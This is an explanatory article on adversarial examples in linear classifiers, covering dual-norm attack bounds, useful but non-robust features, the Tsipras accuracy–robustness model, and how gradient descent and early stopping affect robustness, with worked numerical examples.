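# Non-robust features and gradient descent dynamics in linear models

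## Features, perturbations and gradient descent in a linear model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Adversarial examples are best known from neural networks, but they also fool much simpler models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST collection of digit images. The classifier got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong. When the researchers shifted the pixels by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), it got 99% wrong.

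A linear model multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results, so its vulnerability to small perturbations must come from the weights, which depend on the data and the training algorithm. One explanation is that the input contains many faint features that correlate with the label, each of which an attacker can cancel with a small change, and that gradient descent, the usual training method, puts weight on them even when a more robust feature is available. This happens in some cases but not others.

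A quarter of the pixel range is a large change, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and people still read the altered digits easily. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the change is plainly visible and also meaningful, since the weights point roughly from the average image of one digit to that of the other, whereas the changes that fool deep networks on photographs look like fine-grained noise. This is a fair objection to the comparison with deep networks, but the puzzle remains because much smaller shifts also cause errors. In *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), logistic regression separates 0s from 1s with 99.95% accuracy, and a shift of at most 0.031 per pixel, which leaves the digits looking almost the same, cuts that to 72.96%.

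### The classifier and its training

A linear classifier computes a score from the input coordinates x, the weights w and a constant b:

score = w·x + b, where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The classifier predicts +1 if the score w·x + b is positive and −1 if it is negative. Since the label y is also +1 or −1, the score for the true label, y(w·x + b), is positive exactly when the classifier is right. A feature is any number computed from the input. In a linear model, it is one coordinate or a weighted sum of coordinates.

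Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on an example. The two standard choices are

squared loss = ½(w·x + b − y)²

logistic loss = ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

In *A Toy Model*, Grosse uses the squared loss to study training dynamics. This loss penalises any distance from the target, so a score of 3 is penalised even when the label is +1. The logistic loss keeps falling as the score for the true label grows and never reaches zero, so larger weights still lower it on data that the classifier already gets right.

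Gradient descent starts from some weights, often zero, and repeats one update:

new w = w − η × (gradient of the average loss)

With b left out, each gradient descent step adds η times the average of (y − w·x)x to the weights under squared loss, where η is the learning rate. Under logistic loss, it adds η times the average of yx / (1 + exp(y w·x)). At w = 0, the first update is η times the average of yx, and the second is half that. So the first step from w = 0 changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its coordinate and the label, regardless of how easily an attacker could change that coordinate.

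"Correlation" can mean label correlation, which is how strongly a feature correlates with the label y, or feature correlation, r, which is how strongly the noise in one feature correlates with the noise in another. Noise here is the variation that remains within a class. For example, two pixels that each equal 0.1y plus noise are both weakly correlated with the label, whether or not they share the same noise. Their average predicts the label better than either pixel does if their noises are independent (r = 0), but averaging gains nothing if their noises are identical (r = 1).

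### What an attack does to the score

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, within a limit ε on its size. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, explain, an L∞ limit stops any single pixel from changing by more than ε, while an L2 limit keeps the whole altered image within Euclidean distance ε of the original. Because the score is linear,

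y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

The attacker controls only the last term, and that term does not depend on x.

Under an L∞ limit every coordinate may move by ε. The worst choice is to move each one against its own weight, δᵢ = −yε sign(wᵢ), which takes ε|wᵢ| off the score for the true label. Over all coordinates the loss is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or ε‖w‖₁. Under an L2 limit the worst vector of length ε points straight against the weights, δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂, and takes off ε‖w‖₂. The general name for the norm of w that comes out of this calculation is the dual norm of the attack norm: L1 for L∞ attacks, L2 for L2 attacks. In both cases

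worst score for the true label = y(w·x + b) − ε × (dual norm of w)

Take w = (3, −4, 12), b = 0, and an input x = (1, −0.5, 0.25) with label +1. The score is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. The L2 norm of w is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 and the L1 norm is 3 + 4 + 12 = 19. With ε = 0.5:

| Attack | Perturbation | Altered input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, 0.25) | 8 |
| L2 | (−0.115, 0.154, −0.462) | (0.885, −0.346, −0.212) | 8 − 6.5 = 1.5 |
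| L∞ | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0, −0.25) | 8 − 9.5 = −1.5 |

The L∞ attack flips the prediction and the L2 attack does not, but the same ε allows a longer perturbation under L∞. The L∞ perturbation in the table has Euclidean length 0.87. It is fairer to compare how far each attack must move the input to bring the score to zero. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give the condition that ε times the dual norm must reach the size of the score. Here the required ε is 8/13 = 0.62 for L2 and 8/19 = 0.42 per coordinate for L∞, and the L∞ perturbation then has Euclidean length 0.73. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) makes this point about the 3-versus-7 experiment. The sign attack is the strongest under an L∞ limit, but moving along the gradient causes nearly the same error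 rate with less distortion.

By the same condition, the 99% figure means that for 99 digits in 100, the score for the true label was at most a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights.

Random noise is far weaker than an attack of the same size. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If all weights have magnitude m, the sign attack moves the score by 784εm, while a random shift of +ε or −ε in each pixel typically moves it by √784 × εm = 28εm, because most of the shifts cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to dimension, since many tiny changes add up to one large change in the output. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues instead that the cause is a decision boundary lying close to the data, whatever the dimension. The formula supports the second view, at least as a general claim, because extra coordinates can raise the score as well as the dual norm, and only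 the ratio matters. The boundary can lie close to the data even in two dimensions. If one class is at (1, 0.1) and the other at (−1, −0.1), the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both classify perfectly, but an L2 attacker has to move a point by 1 to defeat the first and by only 0.1 to defeat the second.

All of this assumes that the altered input keeps its true label. Vilucchio and colleagues count an attack as consistent only if it leaves the true score unchanged, which in a linear problem confines the attacker to directions perpendicular to the true weights. Suppose that only the first coordinate determines the true label in the three-coordinate example. A consistent attacker can then change only the other two coordinates, whose weights, −4 and 12, have L2 norm 12.65, and needs a perturbation of 0.63 instead of 0.62. Nearly all of this classifier's weakness therefore comes from its error in responding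 to changes that should not matter.

The dual norm also appears directly in the loss. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) write the worst-case logistic loss under an L∞ attack as ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), where ε is the attack size (c in their notation). The version that Goodfellow and colleagues print also multiplies the norm by y, which is correct for the label +1 but gives the wrong sign for −1.

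### Useful features that an attacker can overturn

So far the formulas concern a whole classifier. To ask which part of the data makes it fragile, one needs a measure for single features, and the standard one comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They first shift and scale each feature f to mean zero and variance one, so that nobody can make a feature look stronger by changing its units. Then they define three kinds:

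- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if the average of the worst-case value of y f(x + δ), over all perturbations the attacker may make, is at least γ, for some γ above zero.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly above zero and it is not γ-robustly useful even for γ = 0. The attacker can turn its average relation to the label negative.

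When the classes are equally common, usefulness is the correlation coefficient between feature and label, so it cannot exceed 1. Ilyas and colleagues argue that standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because only usefulness lowers the loss. They show this for features scaled to variance one and a simple loss, the negative of the average score for the true label. On raw coordinates, the first gradient step is proportional to usefulness times standard deviation, so it also depends on each feature's scale.

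The definitions above concern averages. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, instead judge a feature by its accuracy as a classifier, and count it as robust if the attacker cannot push that accuracy to about zero. The two conventions can disagree. For example, if a feature has usefulness 0.3 and normally distributed noise within each class, and an attacker can lower y f(x) by 0.5, its robust usefulness is −0.2, so it is non-robust under the first convention. It is robust under the second, because its accuracy falls from 62% to 42%, which is worse than guessing but well above zero.

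### Goh's formula for linear features

For linear features the worst case has an exact expression, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived in a comment on the paper. Let the input have mean zero, take a weighted sum a·x, and write σ for its standard deviation. The scaled feature is f(x) = a·x/σ. An attack changes y f by y(a·δ)/σ, and the earlier argument shows that the lowest value of this is −ε × (dual norm of a)/σ. The amount is the same for every input, so it comes straight out of the average:

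robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × (dual norm of a) / σ

Doubling a doubles both the norm and σ, so only the direction of a matters.

Let a = (3, −4, 12), as before, and suppose the three coordinates are uncorrelated with standard deviations 4, 1 and 0.25. Then σ² = (3 × 4)² + (4 × 1)² + (12 × 0.25)² = 144 + 16 + 9 = 169, so σ = 13. If the feature has usefulness 0.6 and ε is 0.5, its robust usefulness is 0.6 − 0.5 × 13/13 = 0.1 against an L2 attack and 0.6 − 0.5 × 19/13 ≈ −0.13 against an L∞ attack. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the attack.

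For an L2 attack and a direction a of length 1, the penalty is ε/σ. The three coordinates above, taken individually, have penalties of 0.125, 0.5 and 2. The third is non-robust however strongly it correlates with the label, because usefulness is at most 1. More generally, any direction whose standard deviation is below ε is non-robust under an L2 attack, however well it predicts. Scaling a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.25 to a standard deviation of 1 requires a weight of 4, which also multiplies the attacker's perturbation by 4.

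*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) found this pattern in trained linear classifiers. Many of the directions along which the data varied least had large weights, and a classifier that could not use those directions was much more robust and only slightly less accurate. Under L∞ attacks, a direction's L1 norm matters as well as its variance. The L1 norm of a unit-length direction is 1 if the direction lies along a single coordinate and √d if it spreads evenly over d coordinates. With 784 pixels, two directions with the same variance can therefore differ in L1 norm by a factor of 28.

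### Two ways to build a fragile feature

Goh applied the formula to pictures of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are unit-length, uncorrelated directions that can be ranked by how much the data varies along them. He plotted the usefulness of each against its robustness to an L2 attack. The directions with fine, high-frequency detail were both less robust and less useful. The plot seemed to contain no directions that were useful but fragile, which are the kind the theory is about.

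High variance protects a direction from L2 attacks and also enlarges the first gradient step along it, so on data like this gradient descent should learn the more robust features first, which doesn't fit the simple story. Tsilivis and Kempe later made a similar plot for very wide neural networks, using features derived from the theory of such networks. The robust features again mostly had the largest eigenvalues, and training fits those features first, although some useful non-robust features also appeared.

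Goh then showed how to build the missing features by combining directions from the plot. His first method pools weak directions. It discards every direction above a chosen level of robustness and adds up the rest, each with a plus or minus sign to match its correlation with the label. For example, if 25 uncorrelated directions each have standard deviation 0.25 and usefulness 0.1, their sum has standard deviation 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The average product of the sum with the label is 25 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.625, which gives a usefulness of 0.5. The L2 norm of the weights is 5, so at ε = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 5/1.25 = 2, the same as for each direction alone. Pooling makes the feature five times as useful without making it more robust, so many weak features can together outweigh one strong one.

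The second method mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Let x₁ have standard deviation 1 and usefulness 0.8, let x₂ be independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, and let the attacker have an L2 budget of 0.2. Then x₁ has robust usefulness 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The mixed feature x₁ + 7.5x₂ has standard deviation √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25, so its usefulness is 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. The L2 norm of its weights is 7.57, so the penalty is 0.2 × 7.57/1.25 = 1.21 and the robust usefulness is −0.57. By the definition, this is a useful, non-robust feature, but it gets all of its information about the label from x₁, which is robust, and nearly all of its fragility from x₂, which is unrelated to the label.

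This is a flaw in the definition, which was meant to pick out signals in the data that predict the label and break easily. Here it picks out a combination even though the data contain no such signal. Almost any data set with one good feature and one irrelevant, low-variance direction will have features that satisfy the definition. The existence of a useful, non-robust feature in the formal sense is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

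Ilyas and colleagues concede this in a remark in their paper and again in their reply to Goh. They argue that their experiments rule out such mixed features, even though the definition allows them. In one experiment, they perturb each training image until a standard classifier assigns it to a different class, chosen by a fixed rule, and then relabel the image with that class. The same procedure applied to the mixed feature moves x₂ by 0.198 but x₁ by only 0.026, so x₁ still points to the old label. A classifier trained on the relabelled data would learn to associate x₁ with the wrong label and do worse than chance on ordinary test data. The image classifiers trained this way did well on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have carried some real information about the new class.

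The fixed rule matters to this argument because faint robust cues can leak into the perturbations when the new labels are random. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) traced at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to these cues. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that the robust features directly oppose the original task under the fixed rule. It also says that some adversarial examples may exploit no predictive feature, only an irregular blind spot of one model. Ilyas and colleagues leave this possibility open too.

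The reply supports the experiments but leaves the definition as loose as before. Goh described finding a short definition that separates pooled features from contaminated ones as an open problem. With only a few named coordinates, a rough test is to remove a feature's fragile part by hand and see how its usefulness changes. Removing x₂ raises the mixed feature's usefulness from 0.64 to 0.8, whereas removing the pooled feature's weak directions leaves nothing of it.

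Even that test depends on the choice of coordinates. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) notes that after a generic rotation of the axes, every coordinate mixes a little signal with some nuisance variation, and the same data can then look like a collection of predictive but non-robust features. If one axis is rotated to lie along (1, 7.5), the contaminated mixture above becomes a coordinate. The choice of axes doesn't affect gradient descent, since Grosse shows that rotating the problem and the starting weights only rotates the path of training. It doesn't affect an L2 attacker either, but it does change the result for an L∞ attacker, whose limit applies to each coordinate separately.

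## How many weak features outweigh one strong feature

Goh's pooled feature combined many fragile directions that were individually weak. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea in a model with one strong, robust feature and thousands of weak, fragile ones. The model is simple enough that every accuracy can be worked out by hand. It remains a standard illustration and appears in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory.

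### The model

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean μy and variance 1, independently of the others.

The first version of the paper fixed p at 0.7. The published version allows any p ≥ 0.5 and uses 0.95 as its example. The calculations here use p = 0.7, d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03.

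x₁ matches the label 70% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A single weak feature has a usefulness of about 0.03, and its sign matches the label with probability Φ(0.03) = 51.2%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The average of k weak features still has mean μy, but its standard deviation is only 1/√k, so its sign matches y with probability Φ(μ√k). Averaging 306 weak features gives 70% accuracy, the same as the strong feature. Accuracy reaches 99% with about 6,000 weak features and Φ(3) = 99.87% with all 10,000. In general, averaging all d weak features gives more than 99% accuracy if μ is at least 3/√d.

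An L∞ attacker with ε = 2μ = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from μy to −μy. The weak features then look like those of the other class, and their average is right with probability Φ(−μ√k). That is 30% for 306 features and 0.13% for all 10,000, so pooling lowers accuracy under attack by as much as it raises clean accuracy. An attack half as large, ε = μ, reduces the average's accuracy to 50%. The attack with ε = 0.06 moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, and its sign can't change until ε reaches 1.

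Goh's formula leads to the same conclusion. The pooled direction has standard deviation √(1 + dμ²) = 3.16, usefulness 3/3.16 = 0.95 and L1 norm √d = 100. The penalty is 0.06 × 100/3.16 = 1.90, so the robust usefulness is 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95. The robust usefulness of x₁ is 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34.

A shift of 0.06 is small next to a standard deviation of 1, but over 10,000 coordinates it adds up to a Euclidean length of 0.06 × 100 = 6, which equals the distance between the two class means of the weak features. The example therefore depends on the L∞ limit. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, prove that when two classes form well-separated spherical normal distributions, fooling the best classifier takes a Euclidean perturbation of about half the distance between the means, regardless of the number of dimensions. Half the distance here is 3, whereas an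 L2 attacker needs to move an input by only 1 to flip x₁, so the pooled direction is more robust than x₁ under L2 attacks.

### One step of gradient descent

A model that averages the weak features is fragile, but gradient descent might not produce that model. The first logistic step from zero makes each weight proportional to the average product of its feature with the label, which is 0.4 for x₁ and 0.03 for each weak feature. The common factor η/2 doesn't affect any prediction, so it can be left out here. The average score for the true label is then

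0.4 × 0.4 + 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.16 + 9 = 9.16

and the weak features supply 9 of the 9.16 units.

The noise in the weak features gives the score a standard deviation of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. Its mean is 9.4 when x₁ is right and 8.6 when x₁ is wrong, so

clean accuracy = 0.7 × Φ(9.4/3) + 0.3 × Φ(8.6/3) = 99.9%

The L1 norm of the weights is 0.4 + 10,000 × 0.03 = 300.4, and the attack takes 0.06 × 300.4 = 18.02 off every score. The two means fall to −8.62 and −9.42, and

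attacked accuracy = 0.7 × Φ(−8.62/3) + 0.3 × Φ(−9.42/3) = 0.2%

A classifier that used x₁ alone would get 70% on both.

Someone who looked only at the largest weight would misjudge this classifier. The weight on x₁ is 13 times as large as any other, yet deleting it lowers clean accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points. Each weak weight is small, and only their number matters. The table keeps the weights at 0.4 and 0.03 and changes nothing except d:

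| Weak features | Their share of the average score | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy (ε = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 36% | 70.9% | 59.4% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 85.1% | 22.8% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

The weak features supply half of the average score when dμ² equals (2p − 1)², which happens at about 178 features. Damage starts earlier. With 100 weak features, the classifier gains less than one point of clean accuracy over x₁ alone and loses more than ten points of attacked accuracy. (Correlated noise would leave the weights after the first step unchanged but make pooling less accurate.)

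On these data, the first step also gives a classifier close to the most accurate one possible. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label are ln(p/(1 − p)) × x₁ plus 2μ times the sum of the weak features. The most accurate classifier therefore has weights in the ratio 0.847 to 0.06, or 14.1 to 1, and the first step gives 13.3 to 1. Both classifiers have a clean error of 0.12%. Further training on unlimited data would only bring the weights closer to the optimal ratio, because the logistic loss is lowest at the true log-odds. Gradient descent is therefore not the cause of the fragility in this example, at least if the goal is clean accuracy.

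### The two theorems

The first theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier's clean error is at most δ, its accuracy under an L∞ attack with ε of at least 2μ is at most δ × p/(1 − p). For p = 0.7, the factor p/(1 − p) is 7/3.

To see why, suppose that the attacker shifts only the weak features. An attacked input with label +1 then has the weak features of a clean input with label −1, so only x₁ distinguishes the two. Cases where x₁ is +1 make up a fraction p of the attacked inputs with label +1 and a fraction 1 − p of the clean inputs with label −1. Answering +1 in these cases raises attacked accuracy in proportion to p and clean error in proportion to 1 − p. When x₁ is −1, the two proportions swap, so answering +1 adds less attacked accuracy per unit of clean error. Attacked accuracy is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

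With p = 0.7, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy has at most 23% attacked accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 2.3%. At 70% clean accuracy the limit is 70%, which a classifier using x₁ alone achieves, so the bound is tight there. The one-step classifier has a limit of 0.29% and an actual attacked accuracy of 0.17%. The bound is much weaker when the strong feature is more reliable. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so 99% clean accuracy still allows up to 19% attacked accuracy, and 96% allows up to 76%.

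The theorem assumes that the noise in the weak features is unrelated to the label and to x₁, but the weak features can depend on one another and the training set can be any size. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, because the same shift against the label works on every classifier the theorem covers. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this may be why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another model trained on different samples of the same data.

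The second theorem is about training a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the average of max(0, 1 − y w·x), here with the L2 norm of the weights fixed at 1. If μ is at least 4/√d, p is at most 0.975 and the training data are unlimited, this classifier has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% attacked accuracy at ε = 2μ. Minimising the loss on attacked inputs instead puts all the weight on x₁, which gives accuracy p on both clean and attacked inputs for any ε below 1. With 10,000 weak features the theorem requires μ ≥ 0.04, so it doesn't cover the worked example with μ = 0.03, although direct calculation gives the same outcome there.

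The proof uses symmetry to show that all weak features get the same weight. At μ = 4/√d, they then act as a single feature z, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and variance 1. Putting all the weight on z gives an average loss below 0.0004. If z has a weight below 1/√2, the inputs where x₁ is wrong push the loss above 0.005 when p = 0.7, so the minimum must give z a weight of at least 1/√2. With that much weight, z determines nearly every prediction, and the attack moves its mean from 4y to −4y. Comparing the same two losses also explains why the limit on p is 0.975. At that value, the loss from the inputs where x₁ is wrong is about 0.00042, just above the 0.00038 from using z alone.

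The argument for training on attacked inputs is that a positive weight on a weak feature changes the worst-case score by that weight times μ − ε on average. Once ε is at least μ, the feature adds noise and no benefit. The published proof has 2μ where it should have μ, which makes the threshold look twice as high as it is.

### Fives and sevens

Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s in MNIST, using 100 passes of gradient descent over the data. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

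| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Attacked accuracy, training images | Attacked accuracy, test images | L1 norm of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.38% | 13.69% | 14.95% | 41.08 |
| Adversarial | 94.05% | 76.05% | 74.65% | 13.69 |

By the dual-norm formula, the attack takes 0.2 × 41.08 = 8.2 off each score of the standard classifier but only 2.7 off each score of the adversarially trained one. On clean test images, the standard classifier got 92.10%. The paper lists 70.05% for the adversarially trained classifier, but this must be a mistake, because it is lower than that classifier's accuracy under attack, and an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The number 13.69 also appears for two unrelated quantities, which is another reason for some caution about the table. The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training is therefore clear only on the training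 images, where it is about 4 points.

The weights fit the model better. Tsipras and colleagues compared each pixel's weight with the absolute value of the pixel's average product with the label. They expected a pixel to help against the attack only if this value was at least ε, which corresponds to comparing μ with ε in the model. The adversarially trained classifier put no weight on pixels below a certain correlation with the label. The standard classifier spread its weight much more widely, including onto pixels with almost no relation to the label, such as those in the nearly blank background.

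Some of that weight may come from chance. If a feature is irrelevant and has variance 1, its average product with the label is typically about 1/√N in a sample of N training examples, even though the true average is zero. For N = 10,000 this is 0.01, a third of the mean shift in the worked example. An accidental average product affects the first gradient step in the same way as a real one. The theorems exclude this effect by assuming unlimited data, so the MNIST classifier may be fragile for a reason the model doesn't include.

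Tsipras and colleagues also ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and ran standard training on only the top ones. As they included more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, as the model predicts. With only a few pixels, standard training produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. This is surprising, since adversarial training could have found the same weights. Perhaps it had not converged after 100 passes, or the weights with the lowest attacked loss were not those with the highest attacked accuracy. Either way, the result suggests that the weak pixels cause much of the fragility, because leaving them out removed it.

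### Fragile data and fragile training

The first theorem proves that, for the model with p = 0.7, any accurate classifier must be fragile. Tsipras and colleagues state explicitly that this conflict between accuracy and robustness is a property of the data, so no change of training algorithm could avoid it. The theorem's result is easy to confuse with a different claim, that gradient descent produces a fragile classifier even when an equally accurate robust one exists.

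More data wouldn't remove the trade-off either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a similar trade-off occurs in a simplified kind of transformer, the network design behind language models, and persists even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples per task. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that, for losses that are linear in the features, the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features and disappears when they are removed. In the Tsipras model, though, a classifier can't reach 99% accuracy without those features.

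Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, object that some of these attacks shouldn't count. Like Vilucchio and colleagues, they count only attacks that leave the true answer unchanged, but they take that answer from a reference classifier, such as human vision. They prove that there is no trade-off if the reference is the most accurate classifier possible. In the Tsipras model, shifting every weak feature by 2μ nearly always changes the most accurate classifier's answer, so the attack is not adversarial under this definition.

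Whether this is convincing depends on what the weak features represent. If they are real evidence about the class, an input whose 10,000 weak features have all shifted to the other class arguably belongs to that class. But if they are faint pixel patterns that people can't see, the human reference uses only x₁ and is less accurate than the best classifier. Suggala and colleagues agree that there is a trade-off in that case. They also show that under the usual definition there is no trade-off if some optimal classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε of each data point. The Tsipras model violates that condition for nearly every input.

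For the second claim, the attack has to leave the evidence for the true class unchanged. Suggala and colleagues prove such a result for data in which only a few features matter. For example, suppose the relevant features give a score with mean 9 and standard deviation 3, and add 10,000 irrelevant features with variance 1 and weights of +0.01 or −0.01. The standard deviation rises to √(9 + 1) = 3.16, and clean accuracy drops only from 99.87% to 99.78%. An attacker who changes each irrelevant feature by 0.18 lowers the score by 0.18 × 100 = 18, and accuracy falls to 0.2%. Setting the weights on the irrelevant features to zero gives a more robust and slightly more accurate classifier. The first gradient step would also produce weights of about 0.01 from chance correlations in 10,000 training examples.

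They then prove a version for gradient descent with unlimited data. Here the irrelevant features are always exactly zero in the data, so the gradients for their weights are zero and training never changes those weights. If the weights start at random values, they keep those values, and an attacker can exploit them. The final classifier is as accurate as possible on clean data, but at least 95% of inputs are open to attack. Training is at fault here, but the case is rather special, since starting the weights at zero would avoid the problem. The irrelevant features also aren't useful for predicting the label, so they aren't non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

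Richardson and Weiss tested the distinction on more realistic data. They fitted statistical models to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then sampled new images from those models, so they could compute the optimal (most accurate) classifier exactly. In 15 data sets they arranged the noise so that the optimal classifier was robust. They then measured the average distance an attacker had to move an image to change a classifier's answer. For smiling against unsmiling faces, the Euclidean distance was 3.14 for the optimal classifier, 0.86 for a convolutional neural network and 0.58 for a linear support vector machine. A nonlinear support vector machine trained on the same images reached 2.23.

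So the fragility of the neural network and the linear classifier was not inevitable given the data. But Richardson and Weiss attribute the linear classifier's fragility to its limited form, since the optimal classifier for these images is nonlinear. Their result is therefore not evidence that gradient descent finds a fragile linear classifier when an equally accurate robust one exists.

The Tsipras model itself provides that evidence when p = 1, meaning x₁ is always right. The classifier that uses only x₁ then has 100% accuracy, both on clean inputs and under the attack of 0.06, and the first theorem no longer sets any limit. The first gradient step from zero still gives every weak feature a weight of 0.03, against 1 for x₁. The average score is 1 + 9 = 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so clean accuracy is Φ(10/3) = 99.96%. The weights sum to 301, so the attack lowers the average score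 by 0.06 × 301 = 18.06, and accuracy falls to Φ(−8.06/3) = 0.4%. After one step, the classifier is slightly less accurate than x₁ alone on clean inputs and far less accurate under attack. Later steps can change this, because the weights don't all keep growing at the same rate.

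## Learning speed, learning rate and when training stops

The first gradient step sets each weight according to how strongly its coordinate covaries with the label. Later steps also depend on what the model already predicts. Under squared loss, an exact formula for their effect shows that gradient descent first learns the directions in which the data vary most. These directions are robust to L2 attacks, so this is the main case in which gradient descent favours robust features.

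### A separate speed for each direction

Suppose the label is y = w*·x for some true weights w*, so that it can be any number and not only +1 or −1. Let the inputs have mean zero, and measure them along their principal directions, which are perpendicular and uncorrelated. Write λᵢ for the variance along direction i. With the factor ½ in the loss, the gradient for weight i is λᵢ(wᵢ − w*ᵢ), so one step gives

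new wᵢ − w*ᵢ = (1 − ηλᵢ)(wᵢ − w*ᵢ)

Every step multiplies the remaining error by the same number. Starting from zero, the weight after t steps is

wᵢ = w*ᵢ × (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^t)

When η is small, (1 − ηλᵢ)^t is close to exp(−λᵢτ), where τ = ηt is the effective time (learning rate times number of steps). The exponential is exact for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. The formula also covers labels of +1 and −1 if w* is the least-squares solution, although some error then remains at the end.

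The fraction of a weight learned by a given time depends only on the variance of its direction, not on how useful the direction is.

For example, suppose a wide coordinate has variance 1 and true weight 1, and an uncorrelated narrow one has variance 0.01 and true weight 10. Each contributes 1 to the variance of the label and has a correlation of 0.71 with it, so they are equally useful. But the narrow one is easier to attack, because an L2 attack of size 0.2 is twice its standard deviation and only a fifth of the wide one's. For a normally distributed label scaled to variance 1, the penalty in Goh's formula is 0.80 × ε/σ, because the average of |y| is 0.80, not 1. The robust usefulness is therefore 0.71 − 0.16 = 0.55 for the wide coordinate and 0.71 − 1.60 = −0.89 for the narrow one.

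Gradient descent learns half of the wide coordinate's weight by effective time 0.69 and half of the narrow one's by time 69. At time 5 the weights are

wide: 1 × (1 − e^(−5)) = 0.99
narrow: 10 × (1 − e^(−0.05)) = 0.49

The model has almost finished learning the robust coordinate and has learned 5% of the fragile one.

### Stopping early under an L2 attack

To see what this does for robustness, one needs the squared error under attack. If the model's prediction is off by e on some input, the attacker can push it further off by ε times the dual norm of w, which makes the squared error (|e| + ε‖w‖)². Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, average this over normally distributed inputs. With s² for the clean squared error, without the factor ½, the result is

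attacked error = s² + 2√(2/π) × s × ε‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

where √(2/π) = 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. At effective time 5 the clean error is 0.905 and the L2 norm of the weights is 1.107. With ε = 0.2 the three terms are 0.905, 0.336 and 0.049, which add up to 1.29.

| Effective time | Wide weight | Narrow weight | Clean error | Attacked error (L2, ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
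| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 3.93 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 0.14 | 2.53 |
| no limit | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4.04 |

The clean error falls throughout training. The attacked error reaches its minimum of about 1.287 near time 7, and after time 62 it exceeds the error of a model that always predicts zero. The exact stopping time hardly matters, since stopping at any time between 2 and 10 gives an attacked error within 1% of the minimum.

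Whether early stopping helps depends on the attack size ε. Scetbon and Dohmatob give two thresholds, which are 0.080 and 0.89 in this example. For L2 attacks smaller than 0.080, no linear model beats the true weights, so training should run to the end. For attacks larger than 0.89, the best model predicts zero, so training should not start. Between the thresholds, they prove that some stopping time gives an attacked error within a factor of 1.6862 of the best linear model's. That factor is for the worst case. In this example, early stopping comes within 2% of the best linear model's attacked error, which is 1.265.

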